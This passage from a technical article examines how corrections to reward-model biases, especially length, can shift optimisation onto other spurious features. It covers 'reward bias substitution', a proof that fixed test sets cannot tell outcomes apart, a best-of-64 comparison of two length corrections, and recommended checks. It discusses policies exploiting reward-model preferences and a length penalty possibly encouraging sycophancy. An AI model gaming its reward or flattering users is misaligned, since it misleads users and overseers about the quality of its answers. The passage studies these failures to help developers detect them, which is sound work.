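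A bias might not carry over for several ordinary reasons. The run was short, at six hundred steps. UltraFeedback prompts may seldom lead this policy to hedge, which would leave training few hedged answers to discourage. Stating a probability for a trivia answer also differs from opening a reply with "I'm not entirely sure". A longer run on other prompts could end differently. A static audit can show which preferences a policy could exploit, but not whether a particular policy will exploit them.

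### Reward bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for the general problem in which a correction reduces a reward model's reliance on one feature and optimisation then acts on other features that correlate with that feature. They classify corrections by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Some other spurious feature changes |
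|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Unchanged | No useful effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They then prove that no score on a fixed test set can always distinguish these outcomes. The proof uses a simple imaginary world in which every answer has three measurable features: length, a second spurious feature such as confident tone, and true quality. The reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length from it. The features are uncorrelated in the test set.

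In the reference policy's own answers, however, they may be correlated. If each feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the formula for the optimal policy implies that removing length from the reward changes the average of any other feature by −ρ/β, where ρ is that feature's correlation with length in those answers. The table shows this change for four reference policies, with β = 1.

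| Length and tone (ρ) | Length and quality (ρ) | Change in tone | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test set, the reward model and the correction are identical in all four rows, so any score computed from them must be identical too, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every test answer. Adding test answers or features doesn't help, because the outcomes differ only because of what the reference policy tends to write.

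The name "substitution" is a little misleading here, because the definition counts any change in another spurious feature, even a decrease. In the third row, confident tone becomes less common. The proof works equally well with a correlation of −0.5, which would make confident tone more common. Someone who reads that a correction caused substitution should therefore check which way the other feature moved.

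The theorem shows only that a fixed test can fail, and Wen's correlations of 0.61 and 0.75 suggest that test scores are often informative. There is also an exception when the test answers come from the reference policy. An evaluator who knows β can then weight each answer in proportion to e^(r/β), once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, and estimate both optimised policies from the same sample. This works poorly if the optimised policy favours answers that the reference policy rarely produces, because the sample will contain too few of them.

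A second theorem states that measuring true quality and every relevant spurious feature in both policies' answers is enough to determine the outcome. This is close to a restatement of the definitions, and it is hard to apply because nobody has a perfect measure of quality or a complete list of spurious features. An evaluator can at best rule out substitution among the features measured.

Under the −ρ/β rule, a length penalty should reduce features that are associated with longer answers from the policy and increase those associated with shorter ones. To look for such links, Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to posts by people who had asked a Reddit forum whether they behaved badly and been judged at fault by other users. Replies that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model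 and the post. A length penalty might therefore encourage sycophancy. The penalty in the Skywork runs had no clear effect on sycophancy, but those runs measured it only by whether the policy abandoned a factual answer when challenged.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning and found that none had enough evidence to rule out substitution. For twelve of the methods, the papers reported better answers from the policy itself but did not check whether other features had changed.

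### Two length corrections under best-of-64

The same team compared two existing corrections: length calibration, which subtracts the reward that length predicts, and the difference-of-means probe, which removes a length direction from the hidden state. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked one before correction and one after. For everyday instructions from AlpacaEval, an AI judge compared the two picks, with an adjustment for length. A win rate of 50% means the correction made no difference. For GSM8K, the table gives the change in the percentage of correct picks.

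| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, calibrated | Within-prompt correlation, probe | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, probe | GSM8K change, calibrated | GSM8K change, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4 | 54.4 | −0.5 | +3.6 |
| Ai2 Llama-3.1-8B | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7 | 46.2 | −3.6 | −0.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1 | 51.5 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
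| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2 | 51.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2 | 51.8 | +0.4 | −0.1 |

*The correlations are for AlpacaEval.*

Calibration cut the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but all four newer models then favoured shorter answers to the same prompt. On GSM8K, the calibrated models favoured longer answers, with within-prompt correlations from 0.015 to 0.146. This is probably because harder problems lead to solutions that are longer and more often wrong, so longer solutions tend to get lower rewards across problems. Calibration compensates by adding points for length, even between two solutions to the same problem.

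The probe did better on most measures, but it helped the newer models only a little. Its average gain on GSM8K, from 62.1% to 62.8%, came entirely from DeBERTa. The three Skywork models' picks improved slightly on everyday instructions and hardly changed on maths.

The correlations also predict the win rates poorly. The probe cut the Ai2 model's correlation with length almost to zero, yet the resulting win rate of 46.2% is the worst in the table. Calibration gave the smallest Skywork model the strongest preference for short answers, and its win rate rose to 51.2%. The judge adjusts for length imperfectly, so a correction that changes the length of the selected answers can change the win rate even if their quality stays the same.

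Two of the probe's developers also led this comparison, and they left calibration at its default strength for every reward model. They say calibration's own developers ran it the same way, but tuning it might improve its results.

### Checks to run on a correction

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on the answers a policy produces when optimised for the corrected reward. A developer can run best-of-N selection or a short training run with the original and the corrected reward, starting from the same policy. The comparison should cover answer quality and at least length, confidence and sycophancy, regardless of which of these the correction targets. The quality judge should not use the same criteria as the reward model, or it may reward the same faults.

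They advise repeating the test with at least two starting policies from different model families, because a correction can succeed with one and fail with another. Developers should also report how much the correction changes the spread of rewards on a fixed set of answers, since accuracy figures don't include this.

If quality falls, the next step is to try the correction at partial strength. The full correction was too strong if removing half of the length term improves the policy's answers but removing all of it makes them worse. If every strength makes the answers worse, length probably gave the reward model useful information.

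None of the experiments above follows all of these recommendations. The BiasReducer runs used two policies from different families but only one reward model, and did not report confidence. The Skywork runs measured confidence and sycophancy and tried two penalty strengths, but used only one policy, one prompt set and one reward model. The best-of-64 comparison covered five reward models, but it drew every candidate from one billion-parameter policy and tracked only length.

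All the GRPO policies had 3 or 4 billion parameters and trained for at most 600 steps. A larger policy, or one trained for longer, could exploit a reward model's preferences more thoroughly, or it could be capable enough to earn the reward by giving better answers. These experiments can't show which effect would be stronger. None of them used an InternLM2 reward model to train a policy or select answers.
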